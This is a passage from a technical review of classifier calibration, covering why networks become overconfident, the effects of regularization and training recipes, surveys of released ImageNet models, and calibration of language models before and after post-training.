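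Depth may add to this. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network of these units with no added constants, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.1 once for each layer, which gives a factor of 1.6 for five layers and 6.7 for 20. Batch normalization largely removes this effect because it rescales the values between layers, so the argument applies less well to the residual networks of 2017.

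But a larger network also usually makes fewer test errors, and an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its test error. Together, the two effects could make ECE rise and then fall as networks grow. Three invented networks, again with the same logit gap for every case, illustrate this:

| Network | Logit gap | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.80 | 0.018 |
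| Medium | 4 | 0.982 | 0.88 | 0.102 |
| Large | 6 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.058 |

This pattern is inferred from the mechanism, and no theorem guarantees it. Alnemari and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in their plain networks, but the ceiling did not cause it, because ECE stayed well below the ceiling.

As with the 2017 networks, a network can have a lower ECE and still have a larger relative error. The large network makes 24 times as many errors as its probabilities imply, and the medium one about seven times as many.

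### Overconfidence without interpolation

Overconfidence can also arise without interpolation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the correct form and far more training cases than parameters. In their setting, each input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true probability of class 1 is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a weighted sum of these numbers. Logistic regression without regularization estimates the d weights from n training cases.

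The theorem lets n and d grow together, with d/n approaching a small constant. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, the actual frequency of class 1 falls short of p by about

Cₚ · d/n,

where Cₚ is positive. The ECE is also proportional to d/n. Ten times as much data reduces the overconfidence by about a factor of ten but doesn't change its direction. This differs from the classical analysis, in which d stays fixed while n grows. There, the chance error, of order 1/√n, dominates, and it is about as likely to make the model underconfident as overconfident.

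In the proof, the overconfidence comes from two errors in the estimated weights. With limited data, the estimated weight vector is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the true vector has length 1 and the estimated one has length 1.1 and is off by about 18 degrees. By Bai and colleagues' formula, predictions of 0.9 would then come true about 86.6% of the time. If the length were correct, they would still come true only 88.6% of the time. An error in direction makes the prediction depend partly on irrelevant variation in the inputs, so the true probabilities of the cases that receive 0.9 are less extreme on average.

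Bai and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with d = 100 and between 400 and 10,000 training cases. The model was overconfident in every simulation, and more so with fewer training cases. The average results almost matched the theoretical curves. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 pictures from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values per picture. The model was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels generated from a fitted logistic model, so the wrong choice of model could not have been the only cause of the overconfidence.

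The result suggests that when the amount of data is fixed, more parameters make a model more overconfident, even when the model is far too small to interpolate the training data. However, each additional parameter in this setting comes with an additional input variable. A larger d therefore means a harder problem as well as a larger model, and the theorem can't separate their effects.

Bai and colleagues also replaced the logistic function with other S-shaped curves, both in the data and in the model, and changed the loss to match. If the curve bends downward at the point where it gives a probability p above 0.5, the model is overconfident at p. The logistic function does so at every such point. Underconfidence requires a curve that bends upward strongly enough, and no curve can do this at every level because it has to flatten out as it approaches 1. They constructed one that works,

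σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z) / 4π for z between −2π and 2π,

with values of 0 and 1 outside that range. In simulations, it gave underconfidence only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. This shows that overconfidence is not a mathematical necessity, but so small an effect in a specially designed model is unlikely to explain the underconfidence of some recent image classifiers.

### Adding parameters in a random features model

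In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) varied the number of parameters independently of the number of input variables. They used the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. This layer turns d inputs into p features, and training adjusts only the p weights of the second layer, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They could therefore increase p without changing the data.

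They derived exact formulas for the limit in which d, p and the number of training cases n all become large in fixed proportion. Simulations with d = 200 agreed with the formulas. In the main example, there were twice as many cases as input variables, and the labels were so noisy that even someone who knew the true probabilities would be wrong about 33% of the time. Clarté and colleagues plotted the calibration error of predictions at 0.75 against p/n for several ways of choosing the penalty:

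- With almost no penalty, the classifier was overconfident throughout, and most of all at the interpolation threshold, where the number of features is just large enough to separate the training cases. There, predictions of 0.75 came true only half the time. Beyond the threshold, calibration improved again.
- With the penalty that gave the lowest test error, the peak in test error disappeared, but the classifier remained overconfident, and its calibration error still rose and fell.
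- With the penalty that gave the lowest test loss, calibration was better. The classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of features grew.

The first two curves resemble the double descent of test error. With the data held fixed, adding parameters beyond the threshold made the classifier less overconfident, so the proportionality to d/n that Bai and colleagues proved need not hold for p/n.

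Clarté and colleagues found that the penalty that is best for accuracy is not the best for calibration. This trade-off arises when a single penalty controls both the direction of the weights, which determines the predictions, and their size, which affects only confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts the size separately. When they applied it to the classifier with the lowest test error, the calibration error dropped to around 0.1%, the peak near the threshold vanished and the error rate stayed the same, so their description of the trade-off as "fundamental" seems too strong.

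*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regularized logistic regression with many input variables. The penalty strength that minimizes calibration loss differs from the one that minimizes refinement loss, the part of a proper loss that recalibration cannot remove. The paper therefore recommends stopping training when refinement loss is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards.

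### When a low loss guarantees calibration

Minimizing the training loss can make a network overconfident. However, Błasiok and colleagues proved that a classifier is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower its loss on new data, even if that loss is far above the lowest possible value.

Because NLL is strictly proper, replacing a miscalibrated probability with the observed frequency always lowers the average loss. If no such replacement lowers the loss, the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

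The general theorem allows only smooth adjustments, because a network can't easily represent a function with sudden jumps. For NLL with two classes, it treats the difference between the two logits as a single score. An adjustment may move each score by at most 4, and it may not move two scores by amounts that differ more than the scores themselves. Let G be the largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and let c be a version of the smooth calibration error that uses these scores instead of probabilities. Then

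2c² ≤ G ≤ 4c.

In the worked example with s = 5, the best adjustment shrinks the logit gap to 2.2 and lowers the test NLL by 0.18. Since c is 0.093, the theorem places G between 0.017 and 0.37. The calibration error must be small whenever G is small, and a large G means that the classifier is miscalibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues offer several reasons why a large network might meet this condition. A few additional layers can smoothly adjust the output, so if such an adjustment would clearly lower the loss, making the network deeper or training it longer should produce it. Logistic regression has no extra layers to make the adjustment, so its probabilities can remain miscalibrated. They also analyze training that minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If an adjustment never adds more than 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error of the trained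 network is at most √λ. By this argument, greater depth should improve calibration.

But the condition concerns the loss on new data, not the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the 2017 image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Those networks interpolated small datasets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. With a very large dataset, the two losses are nearly equal, so minimizing one also minimizes the other. A larger network should then stay calibrated as long as the amount of data grows in step with its size.

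The argument also depends on what developers optimize. Shrinking all the logits lowers an overconfident network's test loss but doesn't change which classes it predicts, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice the gain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this to explain why language models are often better calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models usually stop training before the test loss starts to rise, whereas those of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate keeps falling.

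A second theorem, from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), deals directly with size. It applies to networks that reach the lowest possible squared loss for their number of units, n. For all but a limited number of values of n, such a network is approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group of inputs that a smaller network with k units can identify. If calibration fails within such a group, adding about k units can correct it and lower the loss by at least a fixed amount α. Since the squared loss lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by α only a limited number of times, so there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes. With k = 10 and α = 0.01, at most 1,200 sizes are exceptional, and at all others the calibration error is at most about 0.1.

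This result concerns what networks of a given size can represent. It assumes the lowest possible loss over the whole population and doesn't cover limited training data or the training methods researchers use in practice. The paper warns against reading it as a guarantee of fairness without extra effort. The theorem on smooth adjustments has a similar gap, and Błasiok and colleagues describe its connection to real networks as heuristic.

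### How regularization limits confidence

Early stopping, weight decay, label smoothing and mixup all keep the logits from growing without limit. None of them automatically stops the growth where confidence matches accuracy, so each can stop it too early and leave a network underconfident.

Early stopping ends training before the logits become too large. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a model that has the correct form but at least as many effective input dimensions as training cases. If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without bound, and the estimated probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If it stops at the right time, the estimates approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. In an illustration with 2,000 input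 variables and 1,000 cases, the test error also rose once the model began to interpolate, which did not happen in the CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained.

The right time to stop training in this proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. Developers can monitor the loss on held-out data instead, but this may reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the lowest validation loss in the table was at epoch 50, when the error was 12.4%, compared with 8.9% at the end of training.

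Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had already proved a related result for shallow ReLU networks on a very general class of binary classification problems. With early stopping, the networks' outputs can come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. They also showed that certain interpolating classifiers with a single input variable can't reach the lowest possible error, but they did not prove that early stopping is necessary.

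Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the total loss has its minimum at a finite logit scale. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)s² to the training NLL in the worked example gives the following minima:

| λ | s at the minimum | Confidence | Result at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 5 | 0.993 | Overconfident |
| 0.046 | 2.2 | 0.900 | Calibrated |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.731 | Underconfident |

The same weight decay λ can restrain a larger network less, and so can be too weak for the larger networks in a comparison. Suppose that extra features let a classifier separate the training cases by a logit gap of 2 instead of 1 with weights of the same overall size. It then needs weights only half as large to reach any given gap, and the penalty, which depends on their square, is only a quarter as large. With λ = 0.046, the classifier's confidence settles at about 0.96 instead of 0.90.

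Early stopping and weight decay are closely related. Wu and colleagues compared the path of weights that gradient descent follows with the path that weight decay produces as its strength varies. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, each point on one path has a counterpart on the other that differs by at most 45 degrees in direction and by a factor of about 0.6 to 3.4 in size. These limits are fairly loose, so the two methods are not interchangeable.

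Label smoothing lowers the training target for the labelled class from a probability of 1 to, for example, 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. The loss on a training case is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, and logits that push confidence higher increase the loss. Bai and colleagues note that John Platt used a form of label smoothing in 1999 to reduce overconfidence in logistic regression.

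Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs, with the labels averaged in the same way. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The network can't lower its loss on such blends by giving one class a probability near 1. It is harder to predict how much this reduces its confidence on ordinary pictures, because the network may learn to tell them apart from blends.

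Whether label smoothing improves calibration depends on the network's accuracy. If a target of 0.9 leads to a confidence of 0.9 on new cases, a network with 85% accuracy is overconfident by five percentage points, and one with 97% accuracy is underconfident by seven. Enlarging the network while keeping the same target could therefore turn overconfidence into underconfidence, because accuracy improves while confidence stays the same. Combining several of these techniques makes this more likely, since each limits the logits further.

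### What the simplified models leave out

Linear and random-feature models have fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own. A larger network may learn different features from a smaller one, which affects its accuracy and how far apart the logits are on new cases. Clarté and colleagues name the lack of feature learning as a main limitation of their analysis. Their results and those of Bai and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs and inherently noisy labels. Most pictures in CIFAR-10 have one clearly correct label, so a network's errors come more from limited training data than from label noise.

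The worked example also simplifies by giving every case the same confidence. Real networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so they can become more confident on easy cases without becoming equally overconfident on hard ones. Temperature scaling would make the simplified network perfectly calibrated, but a real network can remain overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

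The theorem on logit growth applies to deep networks only in special cases, for example when training changes a single layer and the network's ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. Its result also depends on the training method. In one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, the popular method Adam separated the training data perfectly but did not approach the max-margin boundary that gradient descent finds.

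Real training runs also end long before the theoretical limit. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ECE of the 110-layer residual network from 2017 was well below its error rate. How close a network comes to the limit depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the regularization.

In the linear and random-feature models, size means the number of features, which is closest to the width of a real network. These models have no counterpart to depth, so they can't explain why ECE rose with depth at a fixed width in the 2017 experiments.

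## Surveys of released image models

Developers have released hundreds of trained image classifiers, and testing one takes far less computation than training it. Several research groups have therefore compared existing networks on the same images, usually the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. These surveys cover many designs, including the ones people use, and the large test set keeps sampling noise low. But the researchers didn't control how developers trained the networks. Developers choose a training recipe for accuracy and usually release one training run per size. A survey can therefore show whether larger released networks are worse calibrated, but it can't show on its own that size is the reason.

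### Accurate and well calibrated at once

The 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues covered 180 models from 16 families. Its main comparison included AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and newer families such as BiT, Vision Transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers. Before any correction, these three families were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet. Their calibration also compared well with that of the two ImageNet networks from 2017, which had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Calibration had therefore not steadily worsened as accuracy rose.

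This comparison shows little about size. AlexNet has 62 million parameters, more than twice as many as the smallest BiT network, and the families differ in almost every other respect. Comparisons within a family are more informative. After temperature scaling, the larger members of most families had slightly higher ECEs, and they always had lower error rates. In one pair of ViTs, for example, the smaller network had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, compared with 11.8% and 0.017 for the larger one.

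A perfectly calibrated network as accurate as the smaller ViT would have a measured ECE of about 0.010 from sampling noise alone. Noise adds less to the larger ViT's ECE, so the true difference between the two is probably larger than 0.007.

ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, because its larger versions were better calibrated as well as more accurate. Its developers trained these convolutional networks, which range from 88 million to 829 million parameters, to predict hashtags on billions of social media pictures. Minderer and colleagues left the reason for the exception to future work. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because larger BiT networks were worse calibrated than smaller ones even when pretrained on 300 million pictures.

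Minderer and colleagues ranked the models in each family by size, which they defined as approximate pretraining computation because parameter counts can mislead. ViT-B/16, for example, has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 but splits each image into smaller patches, so it needs more computation and is more powerful. The two largest MLP-Mixers both have 590 million parameters but differ in their pretraining data, so the last step in that family's size trend is a change of data.

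### What temperature scaling removes

A network's raw ECE depends heavily on whether its confidence is too high or too low on average, which can be affected by details such as when its developers stopped training. Suppose a small network is overconfident by 0.030 because its developers trained it for a long time, while a larger network in the same family is overconfident by only 0.020. The larger network then looks better calibrated by raw ECE.

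Temperature scaling fits a separate T to each network, which removes most of the average error. If a smaller network then has an ECE of 0.010 and a larger one has 0.017, the larger network has more of the miscalibration that no single T can correct, such as overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Several model families in the survey overlapped before scaling but separated clearly afterwards, and the trends within them became visible.

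Some networks have hardly any average error for temperature scaling to remove. Hekler and colleagues found that it barely changed the ECE of a Swin Transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. Methods that fit a flexible curve instead of a single number did better on this network and on the five others the researchers tested.

The 2021 trend within families thus only partly resembles the one from 2017. Guo and colleagues plotted raw ECE against depth and width, and overconfidence was probably the main cause of the rise in ECE. The 2021 trend is in the calibration error that remains after correcting for average overconfidence. It is small, and it doesn't show that larger networks are more overconfident.

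### Pretraining data and pretraining time

Larger networks often get more pretraining, so Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks with different pretraining data. The table gives ImageNet ECEs after temperature scaling for R50x1 (25.5 million parameters) and R101x3 (388 million).

| Pretraining dataset | Pictures | ECE, R50x1 | ECE, R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
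| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Pretraining the smaller network on more than 200 times as many pictures did not change its ECE, while the larger network's ECE rose and then fell as the pretraining data grew. The larger network had the higher ECE with every pretraining dataset, by between 0.005 and 0.013, so the effect of size does not depend on one choice of pretraining data.

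When Minderer and colleagues pretrained R101x3 for longer, its error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, but its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. This increase is about as large as the difference in ECE between the two BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet, one of which has 15 times as many parameters as the other. If developers train their larger networks for longer, anyone surveying these networks can easily mistake the effect of training time for an effect of size.

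A later survey, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger benefit from pretraining data. It compared released networks of the same design with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With pretraining, the average calibration error fell from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for transformers, while the average parameter count stayed the same. These figures are geometric means of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error, which also covers the classes a network did not predict. Most of the 1,000 classes get a probability near zero, so their errors are tiny and make the figures lower than ordinary ECEs.

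The two findings may still be compatible. Hesse and colleagues measured the networks' probabilities before temperature scaling, whereas the BiT figures were measured after it. More pretraining data could bring a network's average confidence closer to its accuracy without changing the calibration error that remains after scaling. The released pairs may also differ in their training recipes, which the BiT experiment controlled more closely.

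### Parameter counts across hundreds of networks

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) is the largest of these surveys, covering 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries, torchvision and timm. Across the whole collection, ECE had almost no correlation with parameter count or accuracy. Within families the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. ECE rose with size among DLA networks, which are convolutional and combine the outputs of many layers, but fell among XCiTs, which are transformers whose attention compares features instead of positions in the image.

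The lack of an overall correlation between size and calibration doesn't contradict the 2017 results, although Galil and colleagues say their findings do. Opposite trends in different families can cancel, and the overall correlation also depends on which families a library contains. The 33 ResNets and 28 XCiTs in their analysis contribute 61 data points but only two basic designs. The XCiT family is better evidence against a general rule, because its larger networks were better calibrated.

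Opposite trends can have the same cause. Suppose a training recipe keeps average confidence at 80% whatever the size of the network, and three sizes have accuracies of 76%, 80% and 84%. If no network is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, the ECEs are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. Size would then seem to improve calibration in a family with only the two smaller networks, and to worsen it in a family with only the two larger ones. ECE alone doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but the collection included both kinds, since some networks had a fitted T above 1 (overconfident) and others had a T below 1 (underconfident).

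Size can also affect calibration and ranking differently. Galil and colleagues measured ranking by how often a network assigned higher confidence to a correct prediction than to an incorrect one. As DLA networks grew, their ranking improved but their ECE got worse, while the reverse happened in XCiTs. A larger network's confidence may therefore be more useful for picking out likely mistakes even when its probabilities are further from the true frequencies.

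Hesse and colleagues also found no significant correlation between parameter count and calibration error among 326 released models. With this many models, a correlation of about 0.11 would normally be significant, so any overall relationship was weak. They describe the correlation between accuracy and calibration error as negative, but it was not significant either. Their measure combines two kinds of calibration error, so their results are weaker evidence about top-label calibration than results based on ECE would be.

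The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), contrasts the 2017 results with the surveys of 2021 and 2023 and concludes that the literature is not unanimous. Part of the disagreement arises because Guo and colleagues enlarged one design under a fixed training recipe, whereas the surveys compare released models. A collection of models can show no overall trend even if enlarging any one of them, with nothing else changed, would make it more overconfident.

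### Newer networks that are underconfident

By 2025, some of the most accurate networks were underconfident, whereas those of 2017 had been overconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared three older networks (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet. BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of pictures. All three newer networks were more accurate than the older ones but had higher ECEs, and their reliability diagrams lay above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence.

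| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt's higher ECE does not mean it is more overconfident than the ViT. If all of ConvNeXt's ECE is underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%, which implies 23 errors in every 100 pictures, but it made only 14. If all of the ViT's ECE is overconfidence, its probabilities implied about 14 errors per 100, and it made 18. Someone using these probabilities to decide which predictions to check would then check too many of ConvNeXt's and too few of the ViT's.

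Size does not explain the difference. Both networks have a little under 90 million parameters, and EVA-S/14, which was also underconfident, is the small version of its design. The pretraining images do not explain it either. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21K, used for the ViT, and ImageNet-22K, used for ConvNeXt, are the same dataset.

Hekler and colleagues describe a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but six networks that differ in many ways are weak evidence for a general trade-off. Temperature scaling also lowered ConvNeXt's ECE below the ViT's without changing any predicted class, so ConvNeXt's higher accuracy did not require poor calibration.

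They also say that their results contradict the 2021 survey, but that survey already contained an early example of the change. Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks trained partly on labels produced by other networks, but treated it as an anomaly and discussed it in an appendix. By 2025, several leading designs were underconfident.

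Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an even larger error in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. They measured EVA02-Large-448, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on half of the validation set. Its ECE was 0.262 before temperature scaling and 0.030 afterwards. They don't discuss the direction of the error, but the model's accuracy implies that it was mostly underconfidence. Two versions of this network are each right about 90% of the time, and a combination of them was right 90.1% of the time. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so it accounts for at most about 0.10 of the 0.262, and underconfidence accounts for at least 0.16. If the error was all underconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 64%.

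### Training choices that lower confidence

Hekler and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence could come from the architecture, the pretraining data or the training recipe. They did not test these explanations separately, which would have required training many large networks. Of the possible causes in the recipe, label smoothing has the most direct evidence.

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the 2021 survey whose developers used label smoothing. To test its effect, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence. Before temperature scaling, the best calibrated versions had been trained with some smoothing. After scaling, the version trained without any had the lowest ECE, including on corrupted pictures. Smoothing had shifted average confidence, which temperature scaling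 can do more precisely, and slightly increased the errors that scaling can't correct.

To see how large the resulting underconfidence could be, suppose the training target for the labelled class is 0.9 and 80% of the test pictures are easy. On the easy pictures, the network's confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 98%. On the hard ones, both are 39%. Its total accuracy is then 86.2%, the same as ConvNeXt's, but its average confidence is 79.8% and its ECE is 0.064. Smoothing of this strength could account for much of a calibration error like ConvNeXt's, but not for the 0.262 measured for EVA02-Large.

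Augmentation may add to the effect. Developers now often train networks on heavily altered pictures. RandAugment applies random changes in color and shape, random erasing blanks out part of a picture, and CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another and divides the label between their classes. These changes usually make pictures harder to classify. If a network learns to give suitably lower confidence on altered pictures, and its confidence is also somewhat lower on unaltered test pictures as a result, it will be right more often than its confidence implies. This explanation is plausible, but a survey can't confirm it because developers tend to use several of these techniques together.

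### Architecture or training recipe?

Minderer and colleagues argue that architecture matters more than size. When they plotted ECE against classification error, each family of models followed its own curve. Enlarging a BiT network made it more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, but neither this nor changing the amount or duration of pretraining brought BiT onto the curve of the ViTs, which had a lower ECE at the same accuracy. They conclude that architecture is probably a major cause of the differences. Since the two best calibrated families, ViTs and MLP-Mixers, don't use convolution, they suspect that how a network processes spatial patterns plays an important part.

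The argument works by elimination, but it does not rule out the other ways families differ, such as augmentation, regularization and other details of training. The survey by Galil and colleagues shows that these can matter a great deal within one architecture. The best calibrated networks in their collection were ViTs, including a very small one, ViT-T/16, with an ECE of 0.0054. But ViTs trained with several other recipes did not perform nearly as well, even with similar amounts of training data. Galil and colleagues compared the settings and augmentations used for the successful ViTs but could not determine what set them apart.

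A direct comparison of convolutional networks and transformers also shows little difference. Hesse and colleagues matched designs from 2020 or later by parameter count, to within one million, and balanced the training methods as well as they could. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy, with average calibration errors of 0.0048 for convolutional networks and 0.0046 for transformers. This suggests that convolution itself is not what made older networks poorly calibrated, though particular designs may still differ.

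On medical pictures, convolutional networks did better. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on four datasets:

- 780 ultrasound pictures of breast tumors, either benign or malignant
- 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions of seven types
- 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina, in four diagnostic classes
- several thousand chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

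Hekler and colleagues first trained only a new final layer and then the whole network, with smaller changes to the early layers. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and had lower ECEs than the two transformers. They attribute this to convolution's focus on local patterns and fine detail, which suits standardized medical images, but they did not test this explanation.

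Part of the difference in ECE may reflect the difference in accuracy, which affects both the highest ECE an overconfident network can have and the sampling noise. This noise can be considerable on small datasets. If a fifth of the breast pictures are in the test set, each of 15 bins holds about ten pictures, and even a perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.9 would have an expected ECE of about 0.07. The agreement among four datasets is more convincing than the result on any one of them.

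A calibration ranking on ImageNet may not carry over to other tasks. ConvNeXt had a much higher ECE than the ViT on ImageNet but a lower one on all four medical datasets. Its architecture was the same in both cases, but the data and the final stage of training differed.

### Size and recipe change together

For anyone interested in size, the main problem with surveys is that larger released networks usually differ from smaller ones in their data, augmentation or label smoothing. Three invented networks show how this can hide an effect:

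| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without label smoothing | 76% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Large, without label smoothing | 84% | 90% | 0.06 |
| Large, with label smoothing | 84% | 80% | 0.04 |

Suppose the larger of two networks is more overconfident when both are trained with the same recipe, but its developers release only a version trained with label smoothing. A survey could then report an ECE of 0.04 for both networks and no apparent effect of size, even though the smaller network is overconfident and the larger one is underconfident. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy would reveal this difference, but not whether size or smoothing caused it.

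Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in one training technique, which helps isolate that technique's effect. Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities of another network, its teacher, improved ECE the most. It helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated. They don't know why, but the teacher's probabilities may act as softer targets than the labels, so that training rewards extreme confidence less.

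Distillation can also distort comparisons between small and large networks. Developers often use it to make a small network imitate a large one. If a library's small networks are distilled more often than its large ones, the small networks will look better calibrated for a reason unrelated to their size.

The effect of training length is harder to isolate. Hesse and colleagues compared standard networks with versions trained under three modern recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which differ mainly in length. The average calibration error was 0.0048 after 100 epochs, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600, compared with 0.0044 for the standard networks. The two longer recipes gave better calibration than the shortest, the opposite of the result for BiT, but 600 epochs were no better than 300, and the recipes also changed the loss and the augmentation. The effect of longer training probably depends on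 the rest of the recipe. With strong enough regularization, extra epochs may raise accuracy more than confidence, as enlarging the plain networks seems to have done in the study by Alnemari and colleagues.

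## Language and vision-language models used as classifiers

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a classification problem with one class for every token in the model's vocabulary. To use such a model as an ordinary classifier, a person gives it a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, the prompt might ask which of four diagnoses, labelled A to D, fits a case, and end with "Answer:". The model computes a logit for every token, but the classification uses only the logits for the four letters. Vision-language models, which also accept images, work the same way.

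### Two sources of confidence

The first source of confidence is the probability of the answer token. Suppose the softmax gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.56, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens such as "The" or "Certainly". Dividing the four probabilities by their total of 0.80 gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.075 and 0.025. The model predicts A with a confidence of 0.70. ECE then means the same thing as it does for an image classifier.

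The second source is stated confidence, where the user asks the model to state how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". This works with services that return only text. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and the softmax doesn't tie it to the probability of the answer. A model can give the token "A" a probability of 0.99 and then write "80%". A result about one source therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

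Some researchers use a third measure for questions without fixed options. They generate many answers to the same question and calculate the share that match the most common one.

Answer-token probabilities depend on how the question is formatted. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model has to see the options before it chooses. Otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them, and neither figure measures how likely the answer is to be right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, even in their largest model.

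### Early results on size

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four language models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. These were base models, which had only been pretrained on general text. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of language tests, ECE fell with size in almost every case. It fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy across tasks, so good calibration was not limited to easy questions.

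Most people use models that have also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models seemed very poorly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) write in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that OpenAI documented a similar deterioration in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

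*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models also differ in their training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

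### What post-training does to token probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison. It tests the base and post-trained versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The last column below gives the post-trained model's ECE as a fraction of its error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident classifier with that error rate can have.

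| Model | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE | Post-trained error | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 30.9% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 20.7% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 27.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 16.8% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 41.9% | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 25.5% | 0.96 |

Post-training raised ECE in all six models, by between 0.05 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.36 (Gemma 3 4B), though the smallest increase could be partly sampling noise. Among the post-trained models, the larger one in each family had the lower ECE. The ratio of ECE to error rate was nearly the same for both models in a family, so the larger models were better calibrated mostly because they made fewer mistakes. Both Gemma models gave almost every answer a probability close to 1.

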